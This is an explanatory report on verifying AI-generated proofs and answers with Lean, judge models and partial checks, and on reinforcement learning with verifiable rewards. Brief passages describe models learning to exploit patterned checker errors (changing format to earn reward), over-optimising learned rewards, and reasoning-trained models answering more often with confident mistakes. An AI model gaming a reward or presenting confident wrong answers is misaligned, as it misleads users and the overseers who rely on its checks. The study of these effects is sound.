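Comparing proofs in pairs worked better. In a knockout tournament, o4-mini picks the better of two proofs until one remains, which takes seven comparisons for eight proofs. A version that uses more computation runs several rounds of comparisons and calculates a rating for each proof. It picked a correct proof 47% of the time, about three percentage points more often than the knockout, so more than half of the winning proofs were still wrong. Both methods kept improving as the number of proofs grew to eight, while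 separate verdicts and scores stopped helping after about five.

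## Can a task without a checker be rewritten so that one applies?

Sometimes a person or model can restate a task, or part of it, in the language of a proof assistant, whose kernel can then check any proposed proof. But no program can confirm that the restatement means the same as the original. People or models have to judge that, so the imperfect check now applies to the restatement instead of the answers.

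This can be worthwhile because a theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof. If people settle the statement in advance, they judge it only once, and the union rule then applies to any number of proofs from any number of generators. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians supplied the target statements for Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

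### Writing a formal statement

Suppose someone claims that two numbers are equal if their difference is zero. To state this in Lean, a translator first gives each object a type, such as natural number, integer or real number, and then finds or writes a library definition for every concept in the claim. The translator next states the assumptions, including any that a textbook leaves unsaid, and finally the conclusion, which must cover every part of the original claim. Lean checks that the result is well formed, and a prover can then search for a proof.

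Even in this small example, the choice of type matters. Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers. The claim is true for integers but false for natural numbers, since 2 − 3 = 0 and 2 is not equal to 3. The same convention can make a false claim provable. In ordinary arithmetic, subtracting 1 always changes a number, but Lean will accept a proof that it leaves some natural number unchanged, because 0 − 1 = 0.

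An accepted proof shows that the statement in the file follows from Lean's axioms, under the definitions it uses and the assumptions it lists. The original sentence could still be false if the translator formalized it incorrectly.

### Wrong statements in benchmarks

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such errors in five collections of Lean problems that developers use to test provers. They wrote programs that search for common hazards, such as division by a value that could be zero. The programs raised 4,833 warnings across 13 released versions of the collections, which contain 10,318 problems in total. Many of these warnings may be harmless, but the programs confirmed 398 faults mechanically, for example by finding a counterexample.

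These totals do not give an error rate. Seven of the 13 versions are variants of miniF2F, so the same fault can be counted several times. Half of the confirmed faults are axioms or unfinished proofs in one collection, ProverBench. In FormalMath, the largest collection, the programs confirmed 141 faults, which affect at most 2.5% of its 5,560 problems. The true share may be higher, because the programs cannot detect a well-formed statement that means something different from the original problem.

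The audit includes several kinds of fault.

| Fault | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing part | A problem asks for an inequality and the cases where equality holds, but the statement has only the inequality | The task becomes easier |
| Wrong domain | "Positive integer" becomes "natural number", which includes zero in Lean | The statement may fail at zero |
| Contradictory assumptions | A statement says that no number below N is a period of a sequence, but zero always counts as one | Any conclusion has a valid proof |
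| Wrong source | The original problem swaps two variables in a formula | A faithful translation is false |

Faults in problem statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with confirmed faults. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected versions and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Neither had solved any of the originals, which were impossible to prove. In ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate problems, many statements were too weak, and repairing them lowered the provers' scores.

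Experts can misjudge a statement too. The audit lists a ProofNet theorem about linear maps as faulty because the formal statement omits the textbook's assumption that a vector space has finite dimension, which the audit describes as necessary. But the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which Lean's library uses, so the formal statement is correct and more general than the textbook's.

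### Three false statements in a statistics library

A prover's failure can also be a sign that the statement is wrong. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) formalised a large part of statistical learning theory, which studies how well models trained on a sample perform on new data. The researchers planned the proofs, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote much of the Lean code. The project took about 500 hours of supervised work and produced about 30,000 lines.

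Three false statements survived several rounds of review by the AI. The first relied on a limit to how much the number of balls needed to cover a set can grow when their radius is halved, but the stated assumptions gave no such limit. For example, if m points all lie at distance 1 from one another, one ball of radius 1 around any of them covers the set, but covering it with balls of radius 1/2 takes m balls. The second gave two alternatives that were both false for some parameter values. The third used the area of a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve, although the curve could rise above the rectangle.

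Lean never accepted a proof of any of these statements. The agent kept reporting them as unproved and proposed ever larger rewrites of the surrounding work, until people found explicit counterexamples. The researchers now recommend that people review each statement before anyone tries to prove it, and again if the proof keeps failing. But repeated failure is a warning sign only when the wrong statement is hard to prove, and a statement that is true but doesn't express what was intended can pass easily.

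### How translation systems test faithfulness

Jana and colleagues list four requirements for a translated theorem and proof. Lean can check that the file compiles and that the proof has no gaps. A judge has to decide whether the formal statement means the same as the original, and whether the formal proof follows the original argument. The researchers did not score the last requirement because they knew of no reliable way to check it.

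If a trusted formal version already exists, Lean can help compare a new statement with it. During training, Jana and colleagues' system, AIProver, receives full credit for meaning when automated tactics can prove that each statement implies the other, and half credit when they can prove only one direction.

The tactics may fail to prove a real equivalence, and two unrelated theorems can pass the test. In ordinary logic, any two provable statements imply each other, because each can be proved without the other. The test therefore has to use tactics too weak to prove the theorems from scratch, or require that each proof really use the other statement.

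New theorems usually have no trusted Lean version. For their final test of 771 passages, Jana and colleagues used two leading models as judges. Each judge compared the Lean statement with a reference in another formal language, and an English translation of the Lean statement with the original passage. The Lean statement had to pass all four comparisons.

The next table shows the share of passages on which at least one of four attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 5 is an Anthropic model, and Numina-Lean-Agent is another system designed for Lean.

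| System | Lean file compiles | File is also complete and faithful, according to the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, single pass | 89.4% | 23.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| AIProver | 94.8% | 36.7% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Code | 100% | 72.5% |
| AIProver with Claude Code | 100% | 79.8% |

Whether a translation compiles is a poor guide to whether it is faithful. AIProver produced a file that compiled for almost every passage, but a complete and faithful one for only about two in five of those. Jana and colleagues also cite ShadowBench, a set of research-level statements for which the best system's translations compiled 61.8% of the time but were faithful only 11.2% of the time. The figures in the last column measure coverage, so a user would still have to find the faithful translation among four attempts. They also depend on the judges' accuracy.

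Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured how well models detect translation errors without a trusted formal version. They asked GPT-5.2 to look for six kinds of error in 92 problems, many of which had known faults. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of those it reported were real. It was worst at spotting errors in the original problem, and only slightly better when the formal statement mistranslated an assumption or conclusion. Such a model can point a human reviewer to suspicious statements, but it would reject many good ones if it decided alone.

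### Proof search can favour wrong translations

Some translation errors make a statement trivial, and a prover is most likely to prove trivial statements. Suppose 80% of a system's translations are faithful, and its prover can prove 10% of the faithful statements and 60% of the unfaithful ones. Out of 100 tasks, it produces 8 proofs of the intended theorems and 12 proofs of something else. Lean accepts all 20, so only 40% of the accepted proofs are of the intended theorems.

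A judge that accepts 90% of faithful statements and 10% of unfaithful ones would leave about 7.2 good proofs and 1.2 bad ones, raising precision to 86%. But if the system keeps drawing new translations until it can prove one, it is again sampling against an imperfect checker. If the prover can't prove the faithful version of a problem, every accepted proof will come from an unfaithful translation.

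Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved the formal version of an open problem, number 124 in a list posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

When several generators compete, it therefore matters whether they agree on the statement before trying to prove it. If each writes its own, an extra generator can add one that is easy to prove but doesn't match the original task, and the system may return that proof.

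### Certificates that depend on a model's scores

Outside mathematics, a proof assistant may be able to check only the last part of the work. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) describes such a system for comparing products with patents. A patent claim lists the features of an invention, and a product normally infringes the claim only if it has all of them.

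The system splits the claim into features and records which ones depend on others. A learned model reads the product's documents and scores how well the product matches each feature. Lean takes these scores as given, adjusts them for the dependencies and calculates a weighted average called coverage, which measures how much of the claim the product matches. This is unrelated to coverage over candidates. The result comes with a certificate that Lean's kernel can check.

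Suppose, for simplicity, that a claim has three independent, equally important features, and the model scores them 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. The average is 80%. If the model misread a document and the product actually lacks the third feature, the last score should be zero and the average 60%. More importantly, the product would probably not infringe. Lean would certify either calculation, because it checks only that the average follows from the scores.

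Koomullil compares the system to a verified calculator, which guarantees the arithmetic but not the figures entered. Guaranteeing the arithmetic still removes one source of error. In the simplified case, it also limits the damage from small mistakes, since an average cannot be off by more than the largest error in any score. But Lean cannot determine how large those errors are.

For the same reason, the certificate can't be used to choose between models. If three models score the same product differently, Lean will issue three valid certificates with three different results. The union rule would let the system return any of them.

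Lean has checked only the basic coverage calculation and the program that generates its certificates. Most of the arguments for the method's other uses, such as testing how a result changes when a court interprets a term differently, are informal sketches. The only case study uses an invented claim about a memory module, so it provides no evidence about accuracy in real disputes.

### Partial checks

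A *partial check* tests one property that every correct answer must have. For example, a report's totals must add up, a program must compile, and a quotation must appear in the cited document. A reliable partial check never rejects a correct answer, but it can accept a wrong one that has the tested property.

Adding partial checks helps only if they catch different errors. Suppose 20% of candidates are correct, and a tenth of the wrong ones have errors that none of the checks can detect. Even if the checks reject all the other wrong candidates, 20 correct candidates and eight wrong ones out of 100 will pass, so precision is 71%. Running the same checks again or drawing more candidates does not change the precision.

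*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* proves a related result about selection. In its example, a generator picks at random from M options, one of which is bad, and the selector receives no information about which one. More samples make it almost certain that a good option appears, but they cannot help the selector distinguish good options from the bad one.

When M is large, this hardly matters, because almost any choice is good. The loss is greater in the reverse case, where only one option is good. Enough samples will almost certainly include that option, but a selector with no further information picks it only one time in M.

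The same paper analyses *local checkers*, which judge the next step of an unfinished solution. Its ideal local checker accepts every step that makes real progress and rejects any other step with probability at least 1 − ν. To choose between a good and a bad step, the system can check both, pick the one that passes, and toss a coin if both do. It then picks the good step with probability at least

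(1 − ν) + ν/2 = 1 − ν/2.

Even a weak checker can therefore be useful. If ν is 0.6, a bad step passes a single check up to 60% of the time, but it passes ten independent checks at most 0.6% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply to a compiler, which returns the same result every time, or to a judge model that is consistently biased toward a particular mistake.

Small errors also add up over a long task. If the system picks a bad step at most 1% of the time, it fails in at most 20% of tasks with 20 steps. A perfect checker of finished work may not help with the steps in between, such as choosing tactics in a Coq proof.

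The paper's experiments mostly tested selecting from finished work. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote eight patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified. With one patch per task, it solved 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of the eight patches worked for 79.0%. Judge models filtered the patches and then compared them in pairs, and the patches they chose solved 76.4%.

A further test supports the idea that a judge needs information to choose well. When the judge chose among patches from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, its choices solved 67.0% of the tasks. With the same patches, letting the judge also read the rest of the project's code raised this to 69.6%.

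### Testing claims against files and data

Reports and spreadsheets seldom have a complete test suite, but many of their claims can be checked against source files. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this without a stronger model or an answer key. One model attempts a task ten times, then investigates its own attempts with access to the task's files and tools.

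The investigation looks for claims on which the attempts disagree and tries to settle them with evidence. It also looks for mistakes that all the attempts share, including requirements they all overlooked. A fresh run of the model then reviews the findings, picks the best attempt and can revise it.

In one example, the task is to find a company's revenue in its final financial report. Two attempts give 100 million dollars, from a draft, and a third gives 120 million dollars, from the final version. The first investigation uses the version history to establish that 120 million is right. The second finds that the currency should be euros. Voting could not have corrected the currency because all three attempts had it wrong.

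Shared errors of this kind were common. On APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in banking, law and consulting, when all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

The researchers tested the system with two models on five sets of office and programming tasks. The table gives average scores out of 100.

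| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Model reads the attempts and picks the best | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Model also has the files and tools, but no set procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, selection only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, with revision | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Perfect selection | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Access to evidence helped, and VeriHarness's procedure and written advice on common mistakes helped further. But selection alone achieved less than a third of the gain possible with perfect selection. Revision can in principle outperform perfect selection because it can correct an error that appears in every attempt, but its average scores were still well below those of perfect selection. The scores are also imperfect because some benchmarks use judge models to apply their marking schemes.

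Most of the benefit came from tasks where the attempts disagreed. With Claude Opus 4.8 on APEX-Agents, selection gained 6.1 points on those tasks and 0.6 on tasks where the attempts gave the same answer. The search for shared mistakes never rejected a claim that all the attempts had right, but it missed many errors. In about 70% of those misses, the model checked a correct earlier result, and the error came in a later step.

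Zhang and colleagues reduced this weakness by letting the model write its own advice after seeing graded failures on other tasks. The model started with no advice, and the method raised its scores on new APEX-Agents tasks by 11.0 points. The method needs graded examples, so someone still has to define what counts as correct.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of mathematical results on 6 October 2026 contains both checked and unchecked work. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that a group can include several proofs or consequences of one result, so the number of manuscripts is not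 the number of problems solved.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version soon after the release. A proof that Lean accepts establishes the formal statement, barring a fault in the kernel or the software around it. Mathematicians still need to check that the statement and its definitions match the manuscript's claim, and that the proof uses no extra axioms. Lean also can't show whether a result is new or important.

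For the other results, readers have to check the whole argument. OpenAI warns that some of these results could contain errors. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians had not confirmed the claims about famous problems. These include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems.

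If Lean accepts a proof, the model's failed attempts do not make that proof any less trustworthy. To judge a result without a formal proof, readers would need to know how often the model is wrong and how well OpenAI screened its output.

The formalised results do not show how reliable the others are, because they may be the ones that were easiest to translate or the ones whose arguments had no gaps. A result without a Lean proof is not necessarily wrong, since OpenAI plans to add more proofs.

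On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, leaving 719, and revised 14 others. Some revisions repaired proofs, while others only clarified conditions. The withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the collection, but after one day of public scrutiny that figure is weak evidence of the final error rate. Techno-Science does not report whether any of the 17 manuscripts had a Lean proof.

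OpenAI had gone further with a smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which came with Lean proofs. The company had helped prepare the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

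## Does training against a checker help on tasks without one?

A proof assistant guarantees the correctness of only the proofs it accepts. A model trained on those proofs may still be wrong when it gives business advice or writes a proof that nobody checks. But the training may teach the model to reason more carefully or follow instructions more closely, and these skills could help on tasks without a checker. In experiments, they carried over well between subjects with definite answers but much less to open-ended conversation.

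### How a checker's verdicts train a model

The simplest method is imitation. One or more models write candidate solutions to a set of problems, the checker discards the wrong ones, and developers train a model to predict the accepted solutions token by token. They can repeat the process with the improved model. As with the union rule, an extra generator adds no wrong solutions if the checker is sound, but it can still make the training data less useful, for example by adding thousands of near-identical solutions to easy problems.

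The other method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, often eight, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, GRPO, scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in eight is correct, it scores about +2.65 and each wrong answer scores about −0.38. Training then makes answers with positive scores more probable and answers with negative scores less probable. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the group provides no direct training signal.

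By imitating other models, a model can learn solutions it would not have found by itself. Zhou (2026) points out in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that RLVR mostly changes how often a model produces solutions it can already reach. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that training a model on new material by imitation and then using RLVR typically works better than RLVR alone.

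### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

Developers usually train on mathematics with a checker and on conversation with a reward model, so comparing the results cannot show whether the prompts or the reward made the difference. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the prompts and the reward separately. Most of their experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, an Alibaba model that has not had the usual training as an assistant. They trained copies of it with the same algorithm, each for 15 passes through 5,000 prompts.

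The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web (mostly on science and engineering), and chat requests. The first two kinds have reference answers, so a checker could compare the model's final answer with them. The checker was a set of rules for the mathematics and a small model for the web questions. The alternative was a reward model trained on human preferences, which scored the whole response without seeing a reference answer. Chat requests have no reference answers, so only the reward model could score them.

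The table shows percentage scores after training. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares responses to open-ended requests with responses from older GPT-4 models, and the score is the win rate.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
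| Web | Checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of prompts and reward made little difference in mathematics and code. The model trained only on chat came within a point of the best MATH-500 score, although only 4.4% of its prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already recognise correct reasoning. Training with the checker was still slightly better on the hardest competition problems, scoring 14.3% on AIME against 11.7% for chat training.

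On open-ended requests, both factors mattered. The reward model helped more as the prompts became more open-ended, while the gains from training with a checker levelled off. On AlpacaEval, the model trained on mathematics with a checker rose from 27.2% after five passes through the prompts to 29.9% after 15, while the chat-trained model rose from 42.4% to 61.2%. More data did not remove the limit either. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained with the same small checking model on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3%.

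The rise from 4.3% to 29.9% may mainly reflect the model learning to answer the request and stop, rather than a large transfer from mathematics to conversation. Before training, 25.6% of its Arena-Hard responses ran to the length limit, compared with 3.2% afterwards. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, gained much less from mathematics with a checker, which raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8% to 23.3%. Chat with the reward model raised it to 35.1%. Qwen3-8B-Base, a larger model without assistant training, showed the same pattern as the 4B model, rising from 14.2% to 35.6% with the checker and to 63.6% with chat.

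The open-ended scores depend on judge models, which may share the reward model's biases. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the AlpacaEval responses instead, the scores were much lower, but the chat-trained model still had a higher win rate than the model trained on mathematics with a checker (21.9% versus 8.9%). It also still led on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for length and formatting. No people graded the responses. Yin and colleagues repeated only one of the training runs, and its scores varied by up to four points, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

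The order of training also mattered. Training on mathematics with the checker first, and then on chat, gave 83.2% on MATH-500, the highest of all the 4B runs, and 80.3% on Arena-Hard. In the reverse order, the mathematics stage lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2%. Training against a checker can therefore weaken open-ended skills that a model already has.

### Other evidence on transfer

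Transfer is stronger between subjects with known answers. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained with a rule-based checker on mathematics. Its average score on four benchmarks of general knowledge and science was 52.6%, up from 44.9% before training. Training with a checker on non-mathematical questions also raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score, from 63.0% to 76.5%.

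Tu and colleagues cite less favourable results. In one comparison across subjects, models made meaningful progress on logic puzzles, simulations and tables when their training included such tasks. In another test, models trained to follow a small set of checkable instructions, such as formatting rules, struggled to follow new ones.

They also warn that published gains can be misleading. In some reports, the trained model samples many answers per problem but the original model samples only one or a few. In others, the test questions may have appeared in the model's earlier training data. Yin and colleagues avoided the first problem by testing all their models the same way, but did not report a test for the second.

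A third problem is that trained models decline to answer less often. Tu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with a model of the same size trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The instruct model left 2,492 factual questions unanswered and the reasoning model left 63, but both were about 17% accurate on the questions they both attempted. Imitation training had almost the same effect, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause. With DeepSeek's larger models, unanswered questions fell from 480 to 81, but accuracy on the questions both attempted also rose, from 27.5% to 34.6%. The change matters most on tasks without a checker, where a user cannot easily tell a confident mistake from a correct answer.

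### Rewards without a checker

Many questions have a known answer that is hard to check by rule because people can word it in many ways. The RLPR method uses the model's own probabilities instead of a checker. After the model writes its reasoning and an answer, the system replaces that answer with the reference answer and calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the reference answer's tokens, given the reasoning. The reward is how much the reasoning raises the average of these probabilities compared with no reasoning, or zero if it doesn't raise the average.

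Averaging the token probabilities makes the reward less sensitive to wording. Suppose a reference answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. The first may be low only because the model would have chosen a synonym. If it rises to 0.05, the average barely changes, from 0.54 to 0.55. If the reward were instead the cube root of the product of the probabilities, it would rise from 0.18 to 0.32.

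With Qwen2.5-7B, RLPR averaged 56.1% on the four general benchmarks, compared with 54.7% for a rule-based checker and 54.8% for a system with a specially trained checking model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its lead over the rule-based checker was larger, 48.5% to 44.4%. But RLPR still needs a reference answer for every training question, so it does not solve the problem of essays or advice, where many different responses can be equally good.

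A plurality vote can replace the reference answer. The model answers each question several times, and the system rewards the answers that match the most common one. Yu and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had been trained this way on the MATH-500 questions. It scored 82.1% on those questions and 50.5% on the general benchmarks, 5.6 points more than before training. This method can make a model more consistent, but it rewards mistakes when the most common answer is wrong.

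For open-ended writing, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) proposes a learned reward that recognises expert work. It warns that models trained without a reliable checker tend to write fluent but poor text. A learned reward can also be over-optimised, as described earlier for best-of-N.

### Training with a checker that makes mistakes

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses both kinds of checker error. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, at random. A correct answer then receives an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. The difference is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect checker, so the training signal is weaker, but correct answers still receive more reward.

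Checker errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because the model can learn the pattern. If a checker rejects 5% of correct answers in one format and 45% in another, the model can earn more reward by changing format without reasoning any better. Cai and colleagues simulated this case with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a checker that also accepted 20% of wrong answers. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after.

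Real checkers gave mixed results. The next table shows average accuracy on the same six benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.2% | 12.6% |
| Rule-based checker | 41.1% | 15.9% |
| Judge model | 29.6% | 8.7% |
| Rule-based checker with correction | 43.1% | 17.3% |

Training Llama with rewards from a judge model made it perform worse than before. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which superficial cues led judge models to accept between 35% and 67% of wrong answers. Rule-based checkers tend instead to reject correct answers. In one mathematics dataset, more than 38% of the answers that such a checker rejected were correct.

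The correction requires an estimate of how often the checker rejects correct answers, which the system gets by sending some rejected answers to a small second model. If the rate is 20%, the system gives each accepted answer a weight of +0.2 and each rejected one −0.8. Correct answers, which the checker accepts 80% of the time, then have an average weight of zero. Wrong answers have a negative average, so training makes them less probable.

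In the simulation with format-dependent errors, this correction raised accuracy to 31.9%. The reason for the improvement is less certain. According to Cai and colleagues' formulas, purely random errors shrink the average training signal without changing its direction, so no correction should be needed to fix the direction. The corrected version also skips GRPO's step of dividing by the group's standard deviation, which may account for part of the improvement.

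### Higher accuracy, less variety

Training against a checker can raise a model's accuracy on a single try while lowering its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in many tries. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, average accuracy rises from 26% to 45%, but coverage with 256 tries per problem falls from almost 100% to 50%.

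Chen, Zheng and colleagues measured this effect with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved at least once.

| Version of the model | 1 try | 4 tries | 8 tries | 64 tries | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.5 | 83.8 | 88.2 | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| After GRPO | 77.5 | 84.6 | 86.6 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
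| After training focused on unsolved problems | 75.6 | 86.3 | 89.4 | 94.8 | 96.6 |

The model trained with GRPO did clearly better than the original model with one try, but with eight tries the original did better. Chen and colleagues attribute this to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Once the model solves a problem one time in eight, 256 tries will almost certainly include a success, so more training on that problem cannot raise coverage, but it can make the model's output less varied. On two harder benchmarks, a similar method raised average single-try accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, while coverage at 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

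Zhou offers an explanation for why rare solutions disappear. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight answers contain no correct one, so GRPO gets no direct signal from them. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the model and can make the rare solution even less likely before GRPO can reward it.

Zhou keeps the model close to its original behaviour on problems that the original model fails in all eight tries. Chen and colleagues do almost the opposite. They concentrate training on problems with few or no successes, and lower the probability of the model's wrong answers to them. Both report better coverage than with GRPO, and both limit the damage that training on easier problems does to performance on harder ones.

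### Can training add new abilities?

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that falling coverage at many tries shows that RLVR does not extend a model's reasoning ability. Chen and colleagues dispute this. They found that some problems the original model had failed to solve in 256 tries became solvable during training, although more of the previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. A model that solves a problem once in 500 tries would still fail all 256 tries about 60% of the time, so this doesn't prove a new ability. Training only on problems with no success in eight tries gave stronger evidence, because it raised coverage at 256 tries above the original model's on the harder benchmarks.

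*What Broke & Why* (2026) agrees with Yue and colleagues and calls its own result "decisive". Training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model raised single-try accuracy by 2.1 percentage points but lowered coverage at 64 tries from 66.7% to 63.3%. This result comes from one training run, and the drop in coverage is small. On a 30-problem test, it would be one problem.

Yin and colleagues found no overall loss of coverage within 32 tries. After training on mathematics with a checker, coverage at 32 tries rose from 33.3% to 38.9% on the 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. On the 2026 problems alone, it fell from 36.7% to 30.0%, a difference of two problems. A loss might also appear only with more than 32 tries. Tu and colleagues cite other work in which longer training, or extra rewards for unlikely correct solutions, seemed to extend what models could solve, including in theorem proving.

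Yinuo Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, claims to settle the question with a theorem. The theorem treats a model as a fixed set of strategies with probabilities that add up to one. Suppose one strategy solves 70% of problems, a second solves the other 30%, and the model uses each half the time. Raising the first strategy's share to 90% lifts single-try accuracy from 50% to 66%, but the share of problems solved at least once in four tries falls from 94% to 80%.

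Liu proves that if each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy solves, any gain in accuracy must make some problem harder for the model. The model can avoid this loss if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. The theorem assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it cannot show whether training creates new ones. Experiments are needed to show whether real models face this trade-off.

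### Combining models trained in the same way

Training several models on the same problems with the same checker could make them fail on the same tasks. In the example with two strategies, the checker rewards the first strategy more often, so training pushes every model towards it. Two models that both use it 90% of the time together solve 75% of problems when each gets one try. If the second model instead used the other strategy 90% of the time, the pair would solve 91%, even though the second model alone would solve only 34%.

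Real models may not converge this closely, because different starting models or chance differences during training could leave them with different solutions. None of these experiments pooled separately trained models, so they do not show how much overlap such training creates.

With a perfect checker and many tries, the simplest way to avoid losing rare solutions is to keep the original model, or an early version from training, in the pool, since it may still find solutions that the final version no longer does. With only a few tries, it may be better to use them all on the trained model, which was still ahead at four tries in Chen and colleagues' MATH-500 test.

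If the system uses a vote instead, losing rare correct solutions matters less, but similar training may make the models give the same wrong answers more often.
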